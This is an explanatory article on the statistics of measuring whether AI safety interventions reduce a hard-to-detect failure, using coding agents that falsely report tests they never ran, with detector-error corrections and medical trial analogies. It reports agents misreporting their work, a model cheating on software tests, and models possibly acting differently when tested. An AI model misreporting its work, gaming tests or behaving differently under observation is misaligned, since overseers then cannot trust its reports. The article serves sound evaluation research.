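# Measuring whether an AI safety intervention works when its target failure cannot be reliably detected

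## What is being measured, and why a missing detector makes it hard

AI developers often change a system to make a particular failure rarer. They retrain the model, add an instruction to its prompt, or adjust its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an output. Such a change is an intervention, and the recurring kind of unwanted behaviour it targets is a failure mode. Testing whether an intervention works requires comparing how often the failure happens with and without it. This is routine when a reader can see the failure in an output. For some failures no one can do that reliably, and the comparison then goes wrong in several ways, most of which medical researchers know from diseases that lack a diagnostic test.

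A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands for a developer, then summarizes what it did. Sometimes it reports a check, such as a run of the test suite, that it never ran. In a hypothetical example, this happens in 2% of tasks without an intervention and 1% with one, though a real experimenter would not know these rates. The behaviour occurred in *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, where agents vouched in four reports for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, described what its finished program would output although the file it delivered differed from every version it had executed. The 2% rate is plausible, since Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* puts severe overstatement of success at 1.8% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions.

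### A controlled comparison

The experiment needs to assign each task at random to one of two arms. In the control arm the agent works as it always has, and in the treated arm it works with the intervention. The outcome is 1 if the report contains a false claim of a check and 0 if it does not. If developers chose which tasks got the intervention, and picked the ones that worried them, the treated arm would hold harder tasks. The difference between the arms would then reflect both the intervention and the difficulty of the tasks. Ranking models from Transluce's data has the same problem, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Transluce warns that a fair comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each agent.

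Written out, each task i has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1), what happens with the intervention, and Yᵢ(0), what happens without it. The effect on that task is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). The average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over the whole population of tasks, or what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as the expected difference between treating every unit and treating none:

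ATE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

A drug trial shows only one of the two outcomes for each patient, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Random assignment gets around it for groups but not for individuals. Each arm is a fair sample of the same population, so the treated arm's failure rate estimates E[Y(1)] and the control arm's estimates E[Y(0)]. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) says the average effect is popular because it is the easiest quantity to estimate, though not necessarily the most useful.

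In the example, the average treatment effect is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is also the risk difference. It is a drop of one percentage point, or one fewer false report per 100 tasks. The risk ratio is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. If the starting rate changes, the same risk ratio gives a different risk difference. On an easier set of tasks, where the agent makes false claims only 0.2% of the time, a risk ratio of 0.5 would mean one fewer false report per 1,000 tasks.

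### What a detector gets wrong

All of this assumes a detector that can fill in the ones and zeros. The detector can be a human reviewer, a second model acting as grader, a script that searches the command log, or a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations). Two numbers describe its errors: sensitivity, the share of true failures it flags, and specificity, the share of non-failures it leaves unflagged. Estimating either one requires a calibration set, which is a set of cases whose true status is already known.

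Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, built a detector for claims that an agent's own records contradict or fail to support. Against human annotation of 2,356 claims, it flagged 87% of the unfaithful ones and left 98% of the faithful ones alone. (A plain request to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims caught only 60%.) Now apply a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 98% to 10,000 tasks in the control arm, 200 of which really do end in a false claim of a check:

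| | False claim of a check | No false claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 174 | 196 | 370 |
| Detector does not flag it | 26 | 9,604 | 9,630 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

At a true failure rate of 2%, fewer than half of the detector's flags are right. There are 49 clean reports for every bad one, so even a small error rate on the clean reports can produce more false flags than correct ones. In the test by Yang and colleagues, a detector with the same error rates was right in nine flags out of ten, because about a fifth of the claims in their sample were unfaithful.

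A detector can also measure something other than the target failure. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a pilot in which a small model worked on coding tasks with contradictory tests, so that no honest solution could pass them all, while the host machine logged every file it wrote. In one batch of 12 runs, a label based on the log alone marked nine as falsely claiming to be done. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report. Since no run in the batch hid a failure, the label's specificity there was 3 in 12. Twelve runs are very few, but it is easy to repeat the mistake of using a log of actions to detect a failure of disclosure.

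### Choosing, grouping and scoring

A trial can use a detector at three points, and a detector that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

Before applying the intervention, an experimenter can use a detector to pick cases where the failure is likely, which is called enrichment. Suppose that all the false reports come from a tenth of the tasks, say those whose test suite takes an hour to run. On these tasks the agent fails 20% of the time without the intervention and 10% with it, a difference that a few hundred runs would probably reveal. Over all tasks, the rates are 2% and 1%. Without a detector, the estimate is still right on average, but nine tenths of the trial is spent on tasks where the failure could not have happened. The experimenter then needs a larger sample or, more likely, runs too small a trial and finds nothing.

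For the analysis, a detector can sort the tasks into groups, using only what was true of them before treatment. Suppose half of the false reports come from very long tasks in which the agent loses track of what it has run, and half from tasks where the tests would fail and the agent conceals that. An instruction to list every command might eliminate the first problem and leave concealment unchanged. The overall rate would fall from 2% to 1%, which is accurate as an average but doesn't mean that concealment has halved. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that an average effect near zero can even hide large gains in some subgroups and large losses in others.

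After treatment, the detector scores the outcome, so its errors distort the measured effect. With the error rates from the table, it flags 3.7% of reports in the control arm and 2.85% in the treated arm. An intervention that halves the failure rate therefore appears to cut it by less than a quarter. Running a million tasks would only make the estimate of this wrong number more precise. Formulas can correct the distortion if the experimenter knows the detector's error rates in each arm.

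I would not treat these losses as interchangeable.

### Rollouts, inputs and training runs

It also matters what the failure belongs to, because "affected" means something different at each level.

A rollout is one sampled response from a language model. Sampling is partly random, so the same task can produce an honest report in one rollout and a false one in the next. A rollout is affected if its report contains the false claim.

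Each input (a task or prompt) has its own failure rate, pᵢ, which can be estimated by running the agent on it 1,000 times and calculating the fraction of runs that produce a false report. An overall rate of 2% could mean that every task fails 2% of the time or that 2% of tasks fail every time. A list of the bad tasks would be very useful in the second case, but no such list exists in the first. Between these extremes, somebody has to pick the failure rate above which an input counts as affected.

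A training run is one complete training of a model, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different habits. If one run in ten yields an agent that makes false claims in 20% of tasks, and the other nine yield agents that never do, the average is once more 2%. Here it is the trained model that is affected. An experimenter who trains one model per arm could see 20% against 0% by luck alone, however many rollouts follow. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change a to a training recipe ψ on an outcome y as

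τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ∅ stands for the unmodified recipe and the expectation runs over whatever random variation the recipe leaves open. Each training run supplies one observation of y. König and colleagues also point out that developers can often train models at the largest scale only once. An intervention that acts on a finished model, such as an added instruction, avoids this difficulty for that model, but the result may not carry over to the next one.

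### Patients and models

The closest medical parallel is a syndrome, a condition that doctors define by its symptoms and that has several causes with no marker to tell them apart. The standard example is sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by a faulty response to infection. For many years researchers enrolled patients by signs such as fever and a fast heart rate, which, as *The 15th Anniversary of Life* notes, many critically ill people show with or without sepsis. Some patients labeled as having sepsis have an overactive immune system and others a suppressed one, so a drug that calms the immune system could help the first group and harm the second. *Perspective on optimizing clinical trials in critical care*, a 2016 review, counted more than 30,000 trial patients over 25 years and no approved drug.

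David, Leone and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation in sepsis trials*, attribute much of that record to trials that mixed unlike patients. Their best evidence is IMMUNOSEP, a European trial that used blood markers to separate the two immune states and gave patients in each state a different drug. Organ function improved by the set amount in 35.1% of treated patients and 17.9% of controls. But this is one moderate-sized trial, and David and colleagues concede that 28-day mortality would have masked the benefit, so the case for sorting patients is promising but not settled.

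False reports by a coding agent are much like sepsis in that one symptom has several possible causes and there is no marker. But the two cases differ in at least three ways, the first of which makes the AI case harder. Sepsis researchers lacked a marker for choosing and grouping patients, but they always knew who had died, while an experimenter with a coding agent may also lack a reliable measure of the outcome.

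An experimenter can, however, copy a model and run it on the same input with and without the intervention, which is impossible with a patient. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) used this approach to study politeness, sending a polite and a non-polite version of each prompt to GPT-4-Turbo and measuring the length of both answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a larger exercise, which compared two models rather than testing one intervention. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, regenerated the last reply with GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared the rate of bad replies with that of GPT-5.5 under the same procedure. Running both arms on the same inputs removes the differences between tasks. It does not quite remove the fundamental problem, since each rollout is still a random draw, but with enough draws the experimenter can estimate pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0) for a single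 input, which a drug trial with one treatment per patient cannot do. Using the same inputs does not make the outputs easier to score, and OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

The remaining difference is that a model, unlike a bacterium, may recognise a test and behave differently in it. If it does, the copies in the laboratory can behave differently from the copy in use.

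### Why some failures resist detection

The most obvious reason a failure goes undetected is that it is concealed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the episodes in which agent and developer fell out of step. The study counted an episode only if the developer visibly objected, so it missed any false claim that the developer believed. An intervention that made false reports more convincing would therefore lower this kind of count and look like an improvement.

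Other failures are observable but take too much work to check. Transluce found omissions harder to catch than active misstatements because a judge had to read the entire transcript to establish that something was missing. Even full records may not be enough. Of the 395 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues collected, 56 stayed unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* considers a harder case, where no amount of reviewing time would produce a label because the action is too subtle or complex for people to see what is wrong with it, even after an explanation.

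People also disagree about what counts as the failure. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports from SWE-chat, the same collection in which Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. Most of that twentyfold gap probably comes from different thresholds, since Transluce counted only flagrant or consequential cases. Deception is harder to settle. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, but they argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. A model that gives wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice may only be executing a trained reflex. A model that lies after being prompted to act as a liar may be role-playing, and in other set-ups the prompt may have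 changed what the model believes, so that its false statement is sincere. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals, and Smith and colleagues suspect that for current models there may sometimes be no fact about what those are.

The choice of label for an ambiguous case can greatly change a result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, but the model cheated on many of the tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

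## How detector errors distort a measured effect, and how to correct them

A detector that catches 87% of false reports and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones made a halving of the failure rate look like a cut of less than a quarter. If the detector makes the same errors in both arms, a short formula predicts the size of this distortion and can be inverted to correct it. The correction requires good estimates of the error rates, which are surprisingly hard to get for a rare failure. If the intervention also changes how easily the detector catches a failure, the errors differ between the arms and the formula no longer applies.

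### From the true rate to the observed one

Let p be the true failure rate in one arm. The detector flags a share Se (its sensitivity) of the tasks that fail, which contributes Se·p to the flagged total. It also flags a share 1 − Sp of the tasks that do not fail, where Sp is its specificity, and this contributes (1 − Sp)(1 − p). The observed rate q is the sum:

q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives a more useful form:

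q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·p

The first term is the rate of flags the detector would produce if the agent never failed. The second term rises with the true failure rate, p, and its slope, Se + Sp − 1, is known as Youden's index, or J. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags failures and non-failures at the same rate, in which case the flags carry no information about p.

Now write q₁ and p₁ for the treated arm, q₀ and p₀ for the control arm, and subtract. The floor cancels:

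q₁ − q₀ = J·(p₁ − p₀)

The expected measured risk difference is the true difference multiplied by J. It has the correct sign as long as J is positive, and it is zero if the intervention does nothing. An experimenter who only wants to know whether there is any effect can therefore compare the raw flag rates without knowing Se or Sp.

Division doesn't cancel the floor, so the risk ratio behaves differently:

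q₁ / q₀ = [(1 − Sp) + J·p₁] / [(1 − Sp) + J·p₀]

Adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 pulls it towards 1, so the intervention looks less effective than it is. But if specificity is perfect, the floor is zero, J equals Se, and Se cancels, leaving the true risk ratio, p₁ / p₀, however many failures the detector misses.

For the coding agent whose false reports fall from 2% to 1% of tasks, the formulas give:

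| Detector | Flagged, control arm | Flagged, treated arm | Observed difference | Observed cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.00% | 1.00% | 1.00 points | 50% |
| Se 50%, Sp 100% | 1.00% | 0.50% | 0.50 points | 50% |
| Se 90%, Sp 99% | 2.78% | 1.89% | 0.89 points | 32% |

The detector that misses half of the false reports measures the relative effect exactly, while the one that catches 90% of them makes a 50% reduction look like 32%. The second detector is more accurate for the absolute difference. Either one would need about twice as many tasks as a perfect detector to show that an effect exists.

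The observed cut equals the true cut multiplied by J·p₀ / q₀, the share of the control arm's flags that lies above the floor. For a 50% cut to show up as at least 45%, a detector with 90% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 99.8% if the agent fails in 2% of tasks, and about 99.98% if it fails in 0.2%. Many detectors output a score, and the experimenter chooses how high it must be to count as a flag. An experimenter who plans to report a relative effect should usually set a high threshold to raise specificity, even though the detector will then miss more failures.

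### Vaccine studies and rare violations

Epidemiologists know this pattern from vaccine studies. Vaccine effectiveness is one minus the ratio of the risk in vaccinated people to the risk in unvaccinated people (some study designs use odds instead of risks), so it is a relative cut, like the last column above.

De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues (2018) proved in *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* that a diagnosis with perfect specificity does not bias the estimated effectiveness of a vaccine, whatever its sensitivity. They then simulated an influenza vaccine that cuts the risk of flu by 70%, from 15% to 4.5%, while another 30% of people catch a similar illness that the vaccine does not prevent. Lowering the sensitivity of the flu diagnosis from 100% to 50% left the estimate unchanged. Lowering the specificity reduced it, and by their formula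 a specificity of 50% would cut the apparent effectiveness from 70% to 35%. Errors in vaccination records mattered even more in this scenario, but an experimenter who assigns tasks to arms by computer knows which arm each task was in.

A specificity of 50% is extreme, but much smaller errors can also distort an estimate. In *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023) simulated studies of 10,000 people in which 20% of the unvaccinated had the disease, and compared the estimated odds ratio with the true one. With a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 92.5% or 97.5% in both groups, the estimate was typically 1% to 3% too high. (This small excess arises because missed cases slightly distort odds when a disease is common.) With a specificity of 99%, the estimate was 8% to 38% too high, a range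 that includes some scenarios where sensitivity differed a little between the groups. A false positive rate of 1% had this effect even though the disease was ten times as common as the coding agent's false reports.

Eusebi and colleagues also reanalysed a Canadian study in which 57 of 3,874 vaccinated people (1.5%) tested positive. If the test wrongly flags 1% of uninfected people, about two thirds of those 57 were false positives. The vaccine's estimated effectiveness was about 93% or at least 96%, depending on which published accuracy figures the team assumed for the test.

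False positives can come from how an outcome is defined, even when the test is accurate. In *Bias in vaccine effectiveness studies of clinically severe outcomes*, Hansen (2024) considers hypothetical cases in which hospitals count every infected patient as a COVID-19 admission, including those admitted for something else. In one case, the vaccine barely prevents infection but prevents 92% of true COVID-19 admissions. There are 160 true and 1,597 incidental admissions among a million vaccinated people, and 2,000 true and 1,960 incidental admissions among a million unvaccinated people. Counting both kinds gives an observed effectiveness of only 55.6%. When Hansen reduced the rate of unrelated admissions from 2% to 0.1%, the observed effectiveness rose to 88.6%. Hansen recommends defining the outcome to minimise false cases rather than missed ones.

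Online platforms face a version of this problem that is closer to AI evaluation, because their detector is itself a language model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the daily share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. If 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, roughly half of the flagged views are false positives, and the measured rate is almost double the true rate. Missed violations matter much less, since a model that catches 90% of them lowers the measured rate by at most a tenth of the true rate. Pinterest's engineers therefore tune their prompts to reduce false positives first, and treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until someone has checked it.

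Dobi and colleagues measured the rate of violations rather than the effect of an intervention. At their error rates, with 90% sensitivity, an intervention that halved the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.05% would appear to reduce it by only 24%.

### Running the formula backwards

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

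p̂ = (q̂ + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The hats mark estimates. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the control arm's 2.78% becomes (0.0278 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 2%, and the treated arm's 1.89% becomes 1%. The corrected risk difference is the observed difference divided by J. J cancels in the corrected risk ratio, leaving (q₁ − f) / (q₀ − f), where f = 1 − Sp is the false positive rate. De Smedt and colleagues point out, for vaccines, that correcting a ratio therefore requires an estimate of specificity but not of sensitivity.

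An experimenter doesn't know Se and Sp exactly and has to estimate them from a calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a standard result that shows how the uncertainty adds up. If the detector scores n tasks, and the calibration set contains m₀ known non-failures and m₁ known failures, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

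SE(p̂) ≈ (1/J) · √[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ]

Running more tasks reduces only the first term inside the root, which is the trial's sampling error. The other two terms come from the calibration set. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and a raw rate of 30%, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 calibration cases even if the trial is infinitely large.

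Ten points is far too wide for a failure that happens 2% of the time. If an experimenter runs 10,000 tasks in the control arm and calibrates the 90%/99% detector on 100 known false reports and 100 known honest ones, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% interval from zero to about 4.2%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity. On average, the detector wrongly flags one of the 100 honest reports. If it happens to flag none, the corrected rate is 3.1%. With two flagged the rate is 0.9%, and with three it is negative. Using 10,000 known honest reports instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.23 points. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed calibration budget between false and honest reports, which here gives about eleven honest reports for every false one.

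The risk difference is much easier to correct than either arm's failure rate, because the detector's false-positive rate cancels when one arm is subtracted from the other. The observed difference only has to be divided by J, the detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. The same 200 calibration cases determine J to within about 4%, and with 10,000 tasks per arm the corrected difference is 1 percentage point with a standard error of 0.24. The false-positive rate does not cancel in the risk ratio, so small changes in its estimate matter a great deal. If the detector flags none of the 100 honest reports, the estimated reduction in the failure rate is 32%. If it flags one, the estimate is 50%, and if it flags two, the corrected failure rate in the treated arm is negative. A trial with a small calibration set can therefore support a claim that the intervention lowered the failure rate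 by about 1 percentage point, but not a claim that it halved the rate.

### Weak detectors

The correction divides by J, so it amplifies errors in the flag rates more as Se + Sp approaches 1. At a J of 0.1, it multiplies them by ten, and at a J of 0 it is undefined. Weak detectors are common. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, had two OpenAI models guess which of two chatbot answers a human had preferred, and J was between 0.14 and 0.46 across six comparisons. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, the 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which is most of the possible range from 0 to 100%.

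Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make a comparison worse if the judge's errors differ between the models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind, which wrongly ruled out a lead for Gemma. When Fiedler calibrated the judge separately for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

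The assumption of equal errors fails in Fiedler's comparison of two unrelated models. It may hold better for one agent with and without an added instruction, but the comparison still shows why an experimenter should estimate Se and Sp in each arm before pooling them. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each side and the difference in J, all with confidence intervals. He warns that pooling can be unsafe even when the interval for the difference includes zero. On mathematics questions, the two models were nearly tied and the judge's J did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction produced a high-confidence estimate of a gap that did not exist.

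### Combining machine labels with a few trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating Se and Sp. The detector labels every task, an expert also labels a random sample of m tasks, and the experimenter measures how far the detector overcounts or undercounts in that sample:

p̂ = q̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here Ŷⱼ is the detector's label and Yⱼ is the expert's. Suppose the detector flags 2.78% of tasks in the control arm. In a random sample of 500 of those tasks, the detector flags 14 and the expert finds 10 false reports. The detector overcounts by 4 in 500, or 0.8 percentage points, and subtracting this from 2.78% gives an estimate of 1.98%. This method doesn't divide by J, so a useless detector can't make the estimate arbitrarily large.

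A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ that controls how much the detector counts:

p̂ = Ȳ + λ·(q̂ − q̂ᶜ)

Ȳ is the failure rate according to the expert, and q̂ᶜ is the detector's flag rate in the expert's sample. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the detector. The best λ is roughly proportional to J, so with a bad detector the estimate relies mostly on the expert's labels. Chen and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes in large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions, and that ordinary prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the detector is perfect. In their simulations with Se and Sp both at 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

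The gap is smaller for a good detector. For the control arm, with 10,000 tasks that only the 90%/99% detector labels and 500 more that an expert labels too, their variance formulas give:

| Method | Standard error of the 2% failure rate |
|---|---|
| Expert's 500 labels alone | 0.63 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.57 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.51 points |
| PPI++ | 0.42 points |

With PPI++, the detector improves the estimate about as much as 600 extra expert labels would, which is useful but less than one might expect from 10,000 machine labels. Rogan–Gladen can even do worse than the expert labels alone. Lee and colleagues give the condition under which this happens. At a 2% failure rate, a detector with equal sensitivity and specificity has to exceed about 98% on both before the correction improves on the expert labels alone. None of the seven judge models they tested on chatbot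 preference data was good enough, and using the human labels to answer the question directly gave a more precise estimate.

Chen and colleagues' ranking applies to estimating a single rate. A trial compares two rates, and the ranking can reverse if the detector's errors are the same in both arms. With 500 expert labels per arm, PPI++ estimates the 1-point difference with a standard error of about 0.54 points, because it corrects each arm separately. Pooling all 1,000 labels to estimate a single J and dividing the observed difference by it gives a standard error of about 0.26 points. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumption of equal errors. An experimenter who doubts that assumption should pay for enough expert labels to correct each arm separately.

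The two approaches also need different kinds of calibration set. Prediction-powered inference requires a random sample of the tasks under study, and a random sample of 500 contains only about ten false reports. Adding more failures to the set, for instance from models deliberately trained to have the failure, biases the estimates. If half of the set consists of failures, the 90%/99% detector undercounts them by 4.5 points, and prediction-powered inference adds those 4.5 points to both arms. The estimated rates become 7.3% and 6.4% instead of 2% and 1%, so a 50% cut looks like a 12% cut. Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer with the same set, because Se and Sp don't depend on how common failures are. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the calibration set and the test set had different base rates.

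That advantage lasts only while the detector performs as well on real failures as on those in the calibration set. Pinterest's engineers worry about a similar mismatch because riskier content may be harder to label, and they draw their validation cases with the same sampling scheme as the main measurement. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues also suggest correcting the measured rate once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of it. The 90%/99% detector is well past that point, since its false positive rate is 1% and the measured rate is 2.78%.

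All of these methods treat the expert's label as correct. If experts miss the best-concealed false reports, the corrected rate includes only the false reports that experts can find.

### No trusted labels at all

With one detector and no trusted labels, a trial can't determine the intervention's true effect. It yields only two numbers, the flag rates in the two arms, but there are four unknowns, the true failure rates (p₁ and p₀) and the detector's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). Eusebi and colleagues use outside estimates of Se and Sp, so their answer for the Canadian vaccine study depended on whose estimates they used.

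Adding a second detector can make it possible to estimate the error rates of both without labelled data. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that if two tests of unknown accuracy are run on the same individuals in two populations with different disease rates, the results determine both tests' error rates and the disease rate in each population. Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply the method to machine-learning classifiers on unlabelled data.

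Two detectors sort each population into four cells: both flag, only A flags, only B flags, neither flags. The four counts must add up to the total, so each population supplies three independent numbers, and two populations supply six. The unknowns are two sensitivities, two specificities and two failure rates, which is also six. Each cell gives an equation. For the first cell it is

P(both flag) = Se_A·Se_B·p + (1 − Sp_A)(1 − Sp_B)(1 − p)

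The multiplication is valid only if the detectors' errors are independent among cases with the same true status. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists this as one of the method's three assumptions. The others are that each test is equally accurate in both populations and that the disease rate differs between them.

A randomised trial seems to supply the two populations for free, since an effective intervention gives the arms different failure rates. Take detector A with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and detector B with 80% and 98%. The expected counts per 10,000 tasks are:

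| | Control arm (2% fail) | Treated arm (1% fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 146 | 74 |
| Only A flags | 132 | 115 |
| Only B flags | 210 | 204 |
| Neither flags | 9,512 | 9,607 |

The solution uses the fact that independent errors leave only one reason for the two detectors to agree more often than chance, namely that both respond to real failures. In each arm, the covariance of their flags is c = J_A·J_B·p(1 − p). Write D for the true effect, p₁ − p₀. Detector A's flag rate differs between the arms by J_A·D, and detector B's by J_B·D. Dividing by the product of these two differences removes the unknown J's:

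(c₁ − c₀) / (J_A·D · J_B·D) = (1 − p₁ − p₀) / D

c₀ / (J_A·D · J_B·D) = p₀(1 − p₀) / D²

The left sides of both equations come from the table. Before rounding, they are −97 and 196, and solving the pair gives D = ±0.01. The experimenter can discard the positive root because it would mean that the agent nearly always fails and both detectors are worse than chance. The negative root is a drop of one percentage point, calculated without any trusted labels.

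If the intervention does nothing, D is zero and both equations divide by zero. The two columns of the table are then the same apart from sampling noise, so they provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns (four error rates and one failure rate), and many combinations fit equally well. If the effect is close to zero, the estimates are unstable because the equations divide by the product of two small, noisy differences. Researchers can still test for an effect by comparing the raw flag rates, as long as the errors are equal in the two arms, but Hui and Walter's method cannot reliably estimate an effect near zero.

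Even when the populations differ, the method needs a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, calculates that 50,000 samples would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points.

A third detector can avoid the no-effect problem. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the general condition for R tests in S populations as S ≥ R / (2^(R−1) − 1), so two tests need two populations and three tests need only one. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three tests produce eight possible patterns of results and so seven independent counts, which match the seven unknowns (six error rates and one disease rate). With three detectors, an experimenter could estimate the failure rate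 in each arm separately, whether or not the intervention works.

But three detectors with independent errors are hard to find for a concealed failure. Language models that grade the same final report are likely to miss the same well-written lies and wrongly flag the same clumsy but honest sentences. A report that all of them wrongly flag is indistinguishable in the counts from a true failure. Detectors that draw on different evidence, such as the command log, the text of the report and the model's activations, are more likely to have independent errors. However, they may also measure different things, as happened with the log-based label in the *Truthgate* pilot.

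Another way is to keep two detectors and choose populations that differ for some reason other than the intervention. An experimenter could split each arm into tasks with long and short test suites before treatment. The four resulting populations give twelve independent counts from which to estimate four error rates and four failure rates. The long tasks will probably have more false reports even if the intervention has no effect. This method requires each detector to be equally accurate on long and short tasks, which is doubtful for any detector that has to read the whole transcript.

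## When the intervention changes how well failures are detected

Any method that pools calibration labels across the two arms, or estimates error rates without labels, assumes that the detector has the same error rates with the intervention as without it. An intervention can break this assumption by changing what a failure looks like. For instance, an agent trained to write tidier reports may make the same false claims in wording that a grading model is less likely to flag.

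Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, call an outcome error differential if the label depends on the arm among cases with the same true status. Error rates that are the same across arms usually make an effect look smaller than it is, but differential errors can also exaggerate an effect, reverse it, or make one appear where none exists.

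### An apparent effect with no real one

Let each arm have its own sensitivity, Se₁ or Se₀, and its own false-positive rate, f₁ or f₀ (one minus the specificity). The ratio of the flag rates is then

q₁ / q₀ = [Se₁·p₁ + f₁(1 − p₁)] / [Se₀·p₀ + f₀(1 − p₀)]

If specificity is perfect in both arms, both false-positive rates are zero and this reduces to

q₁ / q₀ = (p₁ / p₀) · (Se₁ / Se₀)

The observed ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the sensitivities. Suppose an intervention has no effect on the coding agent's honesty, so 2% of tasks end in a false report in both arms, but the detector's sensitivity is 80% in the control arm and 20% in the treated arm. The detector flags 1.6% of control tasks and 0.4% of treated tasks, so the intervention appears to have removed 75% of the false reports. With 10,000 tasks per arm, that is 160 flags against 40, a difference of more than eight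 standard errors, which would be highly statistically significant. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help if the calibration cases all come from the control arm, because it divides both flag rates by 0.8. The corrected rates are 2% and 0.5%, and the apparent reduction is still 75%.

Small changes in the false-positive rate can distort the comparison in a similar way. Suppose sensitivity stays at 90% in both arms but the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, perhaps because the treated agent writes in a plainer style that the grader misclassifies less often. The flag rate then falls from 2.78% to 2.29%, so dishonesty appears to drop by 18% when it hasn't changed. Because 98% of the tasks are honest, a half-point fall in the false-positive rate lowers the flag rate about as much as a 25-point fall in sensitivity would.

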